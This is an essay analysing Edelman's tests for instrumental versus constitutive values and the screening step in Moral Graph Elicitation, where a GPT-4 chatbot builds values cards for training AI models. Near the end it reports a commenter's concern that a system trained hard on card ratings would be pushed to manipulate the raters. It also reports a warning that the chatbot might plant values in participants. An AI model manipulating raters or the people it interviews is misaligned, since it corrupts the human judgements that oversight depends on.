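In a June draft, Edelman (2021) compared the two kinds of reasons to shapes. The careful employee's reasons form a chain. If he speaks carelessly, he will say something his boss dislikes and lose his job. If either step is wrong, he has no reason left. The honest friend's reasons are more like the points of a star, since none depends on another. Edelman calls such reasons bountiful, redundant and untracked. The friend has not listed them all, would carry on if any one of them turned out to be wrong, and doesn't check each time whether the benefits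 have arrived.

An interviewer can find out whether a person's reasons for an activity are bountiful, redundant and untracked without settling whether the activity is part of the ends it serves. Benefits that fit this description can still be effects of the activity. Suppose a woman saves a little money each month. Her savings might help with the rent, an illness, a holiday or a friend in trouble, as well as with things she hasn't thought of. She would go on saving if any one of these uses dropped out, and she rarely thinks about them when she makes the transfer. Yet she may want the money only for what it will buy. By August, Edelman was again writing about parts and wholes, and treating diffuse benefits as a sign that a person has made a constitutive judgement.

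He explains the connection in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Footnotes 2*. He imagines a thousand attentional policies, for talking about feelings, planning projects, gardening and so on, which reinforce one another and together make for a good life. Someone who already lives by many of them and takes up another will benefit throughout their life, because the new policy makes the others work better. This would explain why parts of a good life tend to have diffuse benefits, but the saver's case shows that something can have diffuse benefits without being a part.

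Edelman gave a similar account in *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview recorded after he had handed the questioning over to a language model. He described what people call intrinsic values as a dense core of ways of life that reinforce each other. Money is usually a way *to* a good life, whereas the things in the core are part of it. But he also said the difference between instrumental and intrinsic is "a bit of a spectrum".

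The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked for an intermediate example, and Edelman suggested having a wife or girlfriend. He said a person actually values several ways of relating and connecting, and that one could get these from a combination of other relationships, but a life partner is the best way to have them. This describes someone looking for a partner better than someone who has one. A widower who misses his wife has lost more than ways to connect, and, like Schmidtz's Kate, he can't fill the gap with just anybody.

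### The four questions

The August draft contains four questions for telling which kind of judgement lies behind a policy.

*Are the reasons few and focused, or many and diffuse?* Edelman would ask the driver why it is wise to watch the road. The driver gives one or two reasons, which point to a single outcome, staying alive. The honest friend, asked the same about honesty, gives unconnected reasons and senses that he has only begun to discover what honesty is good for.

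*Would the person drop the policy if those reasons no longer applied?* The driver imagines learning that he will crash whatever he does. The employee imagines learning that what he says doesn't affect whether he keeps his job. The honest friend imagines getting the same benefits by magic, without opening up to anyone. If a person would then turn his attention to something else and think himself better off, he probably adopted the policy as an instrument.

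Edelman answers this question about his own hiring. He once chose colleagues for their brilliance, efficacy and sense of play, but now looks first for people excited by the same long-term trends he is. His teams seem to stay together longer and have new kinds of conversation. He says he would still hire this way if he knew the teams wouldn't last longer, or if something prevented those conversations. But in Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Improvements for Two Things Oft*, a set of working notes, he says he wouldn't write his essays unless he thought they would help people put their values into words. He concludes that writing them serves a good life but isn't part of one. Schmidtz, who loves writing, would presumably answer differently about his own.

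One question is whether the person would hand the task to a clone. The driver would gladly let a clone watch the road, or let a machine keep him safe. Someone who has made a constitutive judgement would rather do the task herself.

*Is her attention divided between the act and its result?* A person who uses a policy as an instrument has to watch the result in case the policy stops working. Edelman's *What the Hell are Values Part 1* describes a cyclist who usually gets lost in thought but tries attending to the wind on his skin. He likes it and decides to ride that way from then on. Because he isn't doing this to get something else, he has no result to check.

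*Values Elicitation Technique*, a guide for teams learning Edelman's method, gives simpler versions of these questions: what the benefits are, whether the person would still live this way if any one of them were missing, and whether she pays attention to outcomes. Removing one benefit at a time is a weaker test than removing them all. The woman with the savings account would pass it, even though she would stop saving if money could no longer buy anything.

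### Do the answers agree?

Edelman reports that these conditions "almost always coincide". He says that someone who adopts a policy for diffuse reasons will tend to give it her whole attention and will resist automating it. If he is right, an interviewer can be fairly confident after one or two questions.

Edelman offers his own experience as evidence. He doesn't say in the draft how many people he asked or describe any case in which the answers disagreed, though "almost always" implies there were some. An appendix introduces an interview in which someone put their values into words, but it has the note "to be done" in place of the transcript.

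His interviews may also have made agreement more likely. Interviewers following the guide begin by asking for a meaningful moment in the person's life, and look for a policy that explains why it was meaningful. If Edelman formed his impression in conversations like these, he mostly heard about policies people already cherished, and seldom about ordinary ones such as comparing prices or checking a child's homework. Frequent agreement also doesn't fit easily with his later remark about a spectrum, because if many things lie between instrumental and intrinsic, people should often give mixed answers about them.

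The table below applies Edelman's questions to four imagined people. The table and the criticisms that follow are analysis of imagined cases, not published findings. The driver is Edelman's example, and the honest woman has reasons like those of his honest friend. The runner wants her two miles as exercise, and wants exercise only for her health. Tomas, a father, cooks for his family most evenings. The word in brackets is how an interviewer would interpret each answer.

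| Policy | Reasons | If the benefits came anyway | Would a clone do? | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | He doesn't want to crash (instrumental) | He would stop watching (instrumental) | Yes (instrumental) | All on the road (constitutive) |
| Being honest with friends | Many, loosely connected (constitutive) | She would still be honest (constitutive) | No (constitutive) | All on the conversation (constitutive) |
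| Running for exercise, for health | Her health (instrumental) | She would stop running (instrumental) | No, the clone would get the exercise (constitutive) | Partly on her pulse and her time (instrumental) |
| Cooking for the family | They need supper, and he likes feeding them (mixed) | He would cook only on Sundays (mixed) | On weekdays, but not on Sundays (mixed) | Partly on whether they are eating (instrumental) |

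Only honesty gets the same reading from all four questions.

In the runner's case, her run is a constitutive means to exercise, yet most of her answers sound instrumental. Those answers correctly describe how she values the run, because someone who wants a whole only for its result also wants the parts only for that result. Edelman's questions can therefore show whether a person values an activity apart from its effects, but not whether the activity is part of the end she names. Knowing the first may be enough for him, since he wants to collect what people value, but an answer of "instrumental" does not rule out a constitutive means.

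### Counting reasons

The number of reasons a person gives for valuing something doesn't reliably show whether she values it as an instrument or as part of an end. The saver has many reasons and values her money as an instrument. The cyclist's only reason for attending to the wind is that it seems a better way to ride. If an interviewer asked Ana why she is honest with Ben, she might also give just one reason, that he is her friend.

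It helps more to ask what each reason is about. The driver's is about arriving alive, which is separate from watching the road. The cyclist's is about the ride itself. Ana's is about a friendship that her honesty may be part of, so the interviewer still has to ask what she thinks friendship is.

### Imagining the whole without the part

Asking someone to suppose that the benefits would come anyway works well for the driver, because taxi passengers already reach their destinations without watching the road. It is much harder for the honest friend, because one of his benefits was intimacy. If intimacy partly consists in letting someone know you, then it is impossible to have it without opening up, just as it is impossible to perform a sonata without playing its measures.

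Someone who tries to answer will have to imagine something else. He might imagine a warm feeling, which a friend who knew nothing about him could also give him. Or he might leave out the intimacy and imagine only the easy conversation and the helpful friend. If he then says he would still be honest, he may mean only that he would miss whatever the question left out.

The most informative reply might be a protest. A person who says "But you couldn't *have* that closeness without being honest" is treating honesty as part of the closeness. A patient who knows of only one cure might say something similar about getting well. An interviewer could ask both whether they mean that nothing else would work, or that anything achieved another way wouldn't be what they wanted. The patient would accept another cure if someone discovered one. The friend would say that a closeness built on lies was not the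 closeness he meant.

Edelman's examples for this question also mix two different changes. The driver supposes that he will crash anyway, so he can't get the benefit. The honest friend supposes that he will get the benefits anyway. Either change removes the reason to do something merely instrumental. But when somebody is looking after a person or a place, the two changes can have different effects. Aristotle's soldier would leave the bridge if a treaty had made his city safe, but he might stay if he knew that the city would fall whatever he did. An interviewer who asked only about the treaty would conclude that his courage was merely instrumental.

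Similarly, Tomas doesn't cook a second supper just to be a good father when his children have already eaten at a neighbour's house. But if they were ill and likely to leave everything on their plates, he would probably cook something anyway. Caring for people means responding to what they need, so stopping when the need is gone doesn't show indifference.

### Clones and attention

The runner refuses the clone's help because the health she wants is her own, and a patient would refuse to let a clone swallow his painkillers for the same reason. So people can insist on doing something themselves even when they value it only for its effects. Edelman partly avoids this problem by also asking whether the person would like to automate the *result*. The patient would be delighted if his pain went away without the pills. But this amounts to asking again whether he would stop taking them if the benefits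 came anyway, so the clone question adds little.

People also hand over activities they value as parts of their lives. A mother who has been up with her baby since 3 a.m. might gladly let a clone do the next feed, though she would be appalled if the clone did every feed. An interviewer would have to ask how much of the task she would hand over.

Attention is the least reliable of the four signs. A person driving well in heavy traffic gives it their whole attention, but so does a gambler pulling a lever in the hope of getting rich. In Values-Based Data Science & Design, Edelman notes that a driver watches the road more closely in heavy rain because the danger is greater. He thinks nobody could adjust a policy this way if its benefits were diffuse. If so, an interviewer could ask whether the person's attention varies with the stakes. But attention to honesty can vary this way too, since Ana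 would choose her words more carefully when Ben is about to leave his job than when he is buying a shirt.

People can also divide their attention between a constitutive means and its results. Tomas tastes the sauce and notices that his daughter has pushed her plate away, and he would be a worse cook and a less caring father if he didn't. Ana may watch Ben's face for signs that he is starting to trust her again. Values-Based Data Science & Design allows for this, saying "One action might have aspects of both." Its example is someone who enters a salary negotiation with a figure in mind and also wants to be courageous or fair-minded about it. An interviewer who took Ana's glances at Ben as proof that her honesty was only a tactic would miss her other reason for being honest.

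Some parts of a good life need no attention. In Values-Based Data Science & Design, Edelman describes Carla, who is so used to being vulnerable with her friends that she does it without thinking. If asked, she would say that it had diffuse benefits, but she no longer has a policy of attending to it. Edelman accepts that his method will miss it in Carla, and hopes to detect it in other people who still have to try to be vulnerable.

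### Janet

Edelman ends his draft by applying these ideas to Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. Janet says the job is the only way her children can eat. If she didn't go, she would feel crushing guilt and might lose the children. She also says she believes in taking responsibility for her family, and that this is the way to do it.

An interviewer would first check whether Janet values taking responsibility as part of living well, then ask what other options she considered. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, Edelman expects her to have found a wide variety of them. If she was looking for any job that would feed her family, he expects a narrower range. In that case, Edelman would treat her search as mainly instrumental and her choice as a sign of a tough situation, not of her values. He proposes leaving such choices out when we work out what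 benefits people.

Edelman is right about the company. Janet would probably leave as soon as she could, and an economist who counted her choice as approval of the job would be badly wrong. He also suggests asking people like her whether they wish they had faced a different choice, which would provide information that her choice alone can't.

It is less clear that her *search* was merely instrumental. Her wages are a cause of the children having food, but feeding small children is arguably part of caring for them rather than a separate result of it. When food is short, a parent who cares for her children will look for whatever will feed them, and may look for nothing else.

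Edelman's four questions would not bring this out. Janet has one main reason for the search, would stop if the children had enough to eat, would happily send a clone to the interviews, and keeps checking how much is left in the cupboard. A father searching for a lost child would answer in much the same way. He has one reason, will stop when he finds her, would gladly send a clone to search the next street, and thinks of little except whether she is safe. Few people would conclude that his search had nothing to do with what he values.

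The range of options is also an uncertain guide, because it depends on how much money a person has. A well-paid mother who wants to take responsibility for her children can consider shorter hours, a different school or a house nearer their grandparents. Janet may care about the same thing but have time to consider only jobs that pay this week. Interviewers who judged by the range of options would more often conclude that poor people's choices did not express their values, and would leave more of those choices out.

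An interviewer could learn more from Janet by asking what she would do if her job search were bound to fail. If she knew that no job she could get would pay enough, she might ring her sister, go to a food bank, or ask a neighbour to give the children their tea. These are all ways of taking responsibility for her family. An interviewer who asked Edelman's question about the options she considered would have missed them if she had found the job first.

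## The screen in Moral Graph Elicitation, 2023–2026

A human interviewer who noticed that a question had missed something about Janet could ask another. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman gave the interviewer's job to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In their process, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, a chatbot asks people what matters to them in a particular kind of situation. It leaves out whatever they care about only as a means, and writes up the rest as a *values card*, a short list of things to pay attention to. Participants then read stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and judge whether those people became wiser. When most participants agree that they did, the process links the two cards. The cards and links make up the *moral graph*, which is meant to guide the training of AI models.

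The step that leaves out mere means works as a screen. Anything the chatbot drops at this step never reaches a card, so nobody can vote for it later.

### Part of living well

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". They apply this idea to Edelman's attentional policies and call policies *constitutive* if they are not merely instrumental to the choice, meaning that someone who follows them "considers attending to them to be part of living well". A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

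Under this definition, a constitutive policy is one that a person regards as part of living well, rather than as part of friendship or any other particular end. Suppose Ana watches for false impressions that Ben may be getting. Her policy is constitutive if she regards this as part of living well, whether or not she also considers it part of friendship. A policy that is part of a friendship is usually part of living well too, because the friendship itself is.

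Naming a whole as large as living well helps the definition rightly exclude cases like Leo's. He wore a suit only to get a job, so although checking that his tie goes with the suit is part of dressing well, he doesn't think of it as part of living well. The disadvantage is that Ana's card doesn't mention her friendship. Someone who reads that she watches for false impressions can't tell whether she does this as a friend or would do it for a stranger.

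Not everything that people value for itself meets the definition. A man may read celebrity gossip every night for no further purpose, yet think he is wasting his evenings and not consider the reading part of living well. Leaving it out seems right if the aim is to collect values. A harder case is a woman who keeps a promise to God although she expects it to make her life worse. Her keeping it meets the definition only if she thinks living well includes doing her duty.

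The word "merely" allows Ana's honesty to pass even though she also hopes to win back Ben's trust. But it sets no minimum for how much someone must value an activity apart from its effects. A man who chose his dentist for her low prices, and slightly enjoys her jokes, does not value his visits merely for their effects. In a footnote, Klingefjord and colleagues concede that such distinctions are "a bit vague" and leave their defence out of the paper.

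### A restaurant for two friends

Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend. She looks for places that are open and that allow the intimacy she values. They count only the intimacy as a value, because whether a restaurant is open has nothing to do with what she wants to uphold, honour or cherish.

That seems right, but the restaurant isn't part of the intimacy. Low lighting and a corner table help two people talk openly, but they would be just as intimate in a parked car if they could talk as openly there. The restaurant is an instrumental means whether she chooses it for its lighting or its opening hours. The definition still works because it concerns what she attends to. Looking for somewhere her friend will feel able to talk may be part of being a good friend, even though the place itself is only an instrumental means.

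The same can be true of opening hours. If the friend is a nurse who finishes work at eleven at night, looking for a kitchen that is still open is a way of taking her life into account. A man might also seek intimacy merely as a means, because he plans to ask his friend for a loan and expects her to be more generous in a quiet corner. Most people cherish intimacy but not opening hours, so a language model that went by the words alone would get the original example right and both of these wrong. The chatbot has to find out why the person wants the feature.

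### What the chatbot asks

Participants in the trial picked one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer. The third is about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Each participant told the chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

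People often reply with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot can then ask what they pay attention to in similar choices, or what good thing the rule is there to enable. It can also ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire who does. Once it has a list of policies, its instructions are to "sanity check" that the policies are constitutive to the person and not merely instrumental.

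Klingefjord and colleagues describe this check in a single sentence. They omit the interview prompts for brevity and refer readers to the project's open-source repository, so the paper does not show how the check is worded, or whether the chatbot asks the person a question or only reviews what she has already said. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, a short description from the organization behind the project, mentions a double check that the chatbot is not "incepting" values (planting them in someone's mind) or finding one that merely sounds good. These are different faults, because a chatbot could faithfully record that Leo cares about his tie and still be wrong to treat it as a value.

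The paper includes the full transcript of one interview. A Christian woman began by saying that the girl should not have the abortion, because life is sacred to God. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and said she would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself then. She said she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions, and that she now thinks about how others would feel. She also said the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes, and the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence".

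If those last questions were the check, they were badly chosen, because they were about what reading the Bible does for her. A man who reads his horoscope only to stop dithering could also say it makes him more confident. A more useful question would have been whether she would still turn to the Bible if it made her less confident.

Her response to the card partly answers that question. Under the card, ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and she objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a religion she considers false. If she cared only about confidence, she should not have minded other people getting theirs from other scriptures. Evidently she also cares whether the guidance is true. The chatbot treated her objection as a misunderstanding about how it would use the card, and asked again whether she was satisfied. She accepted it "only with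 fellow Christians", and the card stayed as it was.

One line on the card lists the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs. The word "consequences" is not enough to tell whether a policy is instrumental. If the woman meant guilt or punishment, she may be obeying only to avoid them, and the screen should probably have dropped the line. But she had spoken about the outcome of her actions and about other people's feelings. Attending to what one's actions do to others can be part of being responsible, just as Tomas's glance at his daughter's plate is part of looking after her. The chatbot would have to ask which consequences she had in mind, and for whom.

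The card also leaves out her mention of other people's feelings and adds feelings of "loyalty and blessing" that she had not mentioned. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 description of the design, had warned under the heading "Leading the Witness" that a chatbot that helps people put their thoughts into words might give them values that are not theirs, or even values that suit whoever runs the system. One transcript can't show how often this happened.

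### "So that" and "part of"

A chatbot could make two opposite errors with the homework question. One is to drop an activity that is part of the end because someone described it as a cause. Suppose a father says, "I sit with him while he works so that we get some time together." A chatbot that took "so that" as the sign of a means would drop the sitting, even though sitting together is how the two of them are spending time, not something that produces time together later.

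Suppose a mother says she looks over every answer because checking is part of doing homework properly. A chatbot that took "part of" as the sign of a value would keep this as a value. But if she wants her son to do his homework properly only for the sake of his grades, and would let him skip it if the school promised the same grades anyway, the chatbot would have kept something she values only for its results.

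The father and the mother need different follow-up questions. The chatbot could ask the father what else would give him the time he wants. If he says they could go fishing instead, he has named another way of spending time together, which suggests that sitting with his son is a specification of his end and not a cause of it. More questions about checking would not help with the mother. The chatbot has to ask her whether she would still want the homework done if the grades were safe.

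Some of the chatbot's questions make it more likely to drop activities that are parts of the ends they serve. Asking what good thing a rule is there to *enable* invites people to name a result, even when they follow the rule for another reason. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the trial, gives the example of a participant who wants ChatGPT to tell the girl to talk to her local religious leader. The institute classes this as a rule and looks for the reason behind it, which might be that she should have wise mentors in her life.

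If the participant only wants the girl to get good advice, a card about wise mentors is a fair reading, and an experienced aunt could help her as well as a priest could. But a Catholic who wants her to see a priest may be thinking of confession, which her aunt cannot hear. In that case the priest is part of what he is recommending, and the card would leave that out. The institute says that the chatbot usually finds a "more universal value that many would agree with". That makes agreement easier to reach, but making a value more universal can remove the part that mattered to the person who held it.

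A card that wrongly includes a mere means is easier to correct than one that wrongly omits part of an end, because people are less likely to notice what is absent. The mother can see and edit her card, so she might notice that the line about checking answers doesn't belong there. Another participant may supply a missing value, but this helps less if the chatbot regularly misreads people who talk about their lives in practical terms than if it drops values at random. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected a problem of this kind and warned that the process might favour people who are more introspective, better educated or more fluent in English.

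### From discipline to curiosity

One card from the parenting question, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement from disciplined actions. Each strategy seems to be only a means, since a parent would abandon it for a better one. But as in the restaurant example, looking for a strategy that suits the child could be part of being a good parent.

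The next stage raises a more serious doubt. GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who moves from the card "Inspiring Discipline" to another, "Igniting Curiosity". In the notes it generated first, the person had wanted discipline in order to foster achievement and personal growth, then found that curiosity was "a more powerful driver" of both. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both values point towards the same good, but one reaches it more effectively.

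People replace an instrument when another works better, as when a patient changes drugs. If discipline is only a driver of personal growth, the screen should have kept both it and curiosity out of the graph. If discipline is part of growing up well, a boy who is curious about everything but has never learned to finish a dull task still lacks something. Curiosity's stronger effect on growth would then be no reason to stop caring about discipline.

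The paper's definition of wisdom allows a better description. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it against other concerns. A father might have wanted his son to become absorbed in something worthwhile and assumed this meant sticking to a timetable. If he comes to see curiosity as a better account of what he wanted, he has changed his specification of the end, as Nora did when she stopped thinking of a good holiday as a rest.

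But the finished story mixes this with a claim about results. Its narrator, exhausted by routines, concludes that curiosity can lead to growth in a "more enjoyable and sustainable way". A participant who agreed that the narrator had become wiser may have meant that he understood his end better, or only that he had found a method that worked, and the graph records the same link in either case.

### What the trial measured

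OpenAI funded the trial, which took place in 2023. The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took about 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97 per cent reached a values card, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented. Once duplicates were removed, the graph had 85 values and 100 links. When researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. People who began with an ideological slogan felt as well represented as everyone else.

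These results show that ordinary people could finish the interview and that most liked what it produced, but not that the screen worked, since a screen that let everything through would have made it even easier to reach a card. The Meaning Alignment Institute says in a footnote to its report that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that when there isn't, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. So reaching a card doesn't mean that the person's original concern passed the screen.

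The figures on feeling represented have a similar limitation. One survey question asked people whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, but people also care about means. Leo could truthfully say that a card about dressing well for interviews expressed what he cared about that week.

The participants were also judging only the interview and the graph, since none had used a model trained on it. The institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

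### How to test the screen

Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how often the chatbot correctly separated means from values. Researchers who wanted to measure this would need a list of every criterion people mentioned, including those the chatbot dropped, because the finished cards contain only the ones it kept. They would also need a more careful judgement to compare with the chatbot's.

Two trained interviewers who did not know the chatbot's decisions could each question the same people on another day. They could ask whether a person would keep following a policy if its results would come without it, or if the results became impossible, and whether she wants the larger end for itself. They should record separately whether an activity is part of the end she names and whether she values it only for its effects, because both are true of the runner who exercises for her health. If the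 interviewers often disagreed, there would be no settled answer to compare with the chatbot's.

Suppose people mention 1,000 criteria and the interviewers judge 800 to be values and 200 to be mere means. The table compares three hypothetical screens.

| What the screen drops | Values kept | Means kept | Share of kept criteria that are values | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 200 | 80% | 80% |
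| 10% of values, 60% of means | 720 | 80 | 90% | 84% |
| 30% of values, 90% of means | 560 | 20 | 97% | 74% |

The strictest screen lets the fewest non-values onto the cards, but it also sorts the fewest criteria correctly because it rejects 240 values. A screen that accepts everything still sorts 80 per cent correctly, because 80 per cent of the criteria are values. Interviews that open with a question about abortion or raising children could easily produce a similarly high share of values. Researchers should therefore report how many values a screen rejects and how many non-values it accepts, as well as its overall accuracy.

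They could also vary the interview. In a comment on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a LessWrong post announcing the paper, a reader asked whether there were data on how changing the process affects the results. Running some interviews without the check would show whether it makes a difference. In others, the chatbot could ask what following a policy is like before asking what the policy is good for, since thinking about usefulness can make an activity less appealing.

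A cheaper test would use actors with scripts, so the researchers would know the right verdict in advance. One actor could play the father, who sits with his son for the company, and another the mother, who checks answers for the grades. Scripted reasons are tidier than real ones, so a chatbot that failed this test would probably do worse in real interviews, and one that passed might still struggle there. Either result would apply only to the model and prompts tested, and newer models may ask better questions than GPT-4 did in 2023.

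### Recording what a value is part of

Even a perfect screen would only determine which policies go on a card, without recording how one value relates to another. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems and institutions need this information too. They propose *thick models of value*, which have enough structure to distinguish values from things like fads and addictions but leave open which values people should hold. One of their examples is the idea of values as attentional policies.

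Such models would preserve the reasons that rankings leave out, for example that someone puts health first *in order to* be present for her children. Edelman and colleagues also note that many philosophers think values support one another in networks; integrity, for example, requires both honesty and courage. They argue that a system with access to the reasons behind a value can apply it in situations that nobody asked about.

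Suppose a father wants to stay healthy so that he can be there for his children, and a doctor offers him a treatment that would add two years to his life but keep him in a distant clinic until they had grown up. An adviser who knew only that he put health first would recommend the treatment, but one who knew why he did would not. The screen would drop his health as a mere means and keep his attention to his children, and an adviser who knew only about that attention would also give the right advice. Little is lost by dropping health, because any competent adviser knows that a healthy father can do more with his children.

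An adviser can tell from general knowledge that good health helps people look after their children, but has to learn from Ana whether she regards frankness about poems as part of friendship. People disagree about how much frankness belongs in a friendship, and the two poets who always praised each other's work were happy with very little. So if a record of values can include only some of the relations between those values, it should include the constitutive ones.

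In the form that Klingefjord and colleagues tested, neither the cards nor the graph records these relations. A card lists what someone attends to, and a link shows that participants consider one value wiser than another in a certain context. In its 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute said that one value can make another unnecessary to consider, either by containing it or by balancing it against something else. Containment is close to the relation between a whole and its part, but the graph uses the same link in both cases, so it doesn't record which reason applied.

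Removing duplicates loses more of this information. The process merges two cards if people following them would attend to exactly the same things and each feel that the other's card fully captured what they cared about. Suppose Ana looks for moments to correct a false impression because she is Ben's friend, and a journalist looks for them because he thinks accuracy is part of doing his job well. If each felt that the other's card fully captured what they cared about, the cards would be merged, although Ana might stop looking for these moments when the friendship ended and the journalist when he retired. The title or description might have mentioned the friendship, but in a talk on the process, Klingefjord and colleagues tell the audience to ignore both because they are generated and not very important.

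A simple remedy would be to add a line to each card for what the person thinks the policy is part of. Ana's might read "being a good friend to Ben" and the journalist's "reporting well". The two cards could still share the same list of policies. The interview would take longer, and some people would not know what to write, but the answers would also help with screening. If the mother wrote "doing homework properly", the chatbot could then ask why she wanted that.

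More ambitiously, Edelman and colleagues hope that a fuller account of what people consider "constitutive of authentic relationships" would make it harder for a social media company to mistake compulsive scrolling for connection. A company that knows only that a woman spent two hours looking at her friends' photographs may conclude that she wanted to. If it also knew that connection, for her, consists partly in having someone she can ring with bad news, it would have reason to doubt that the two hours gave her much connection. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

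The LessWrong commenter doubted that the format of the values matters as much as Klingefjord and colleagues suggest. Their paper claims that constitutive policies are closer to what people really care about, and therefore less likely to cause harm when an AI system pursues them single-mindedly. The commenter replied that a system trained hard to produce text that people rate as fitting a card would still have an incentive to manipulate the raters. On this view, the process gets good results because a language model trained on ordinary human writing applies the cards gently and fills the gaps with common sense. The format mainly determines how much of the reasoning people can read and how much they leave to the model.

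If that is right, the screen's mistakes may often do little damage to the advice. A model that reads a friendship card that doesn't mention honesty will probably not advise Ana to lie to Ben. But Klingefjord and colleagues also want people to be able to trace a model's behaviour to values that participants gave, and nobody could trace Ana's advice to a value the screen had dropped.
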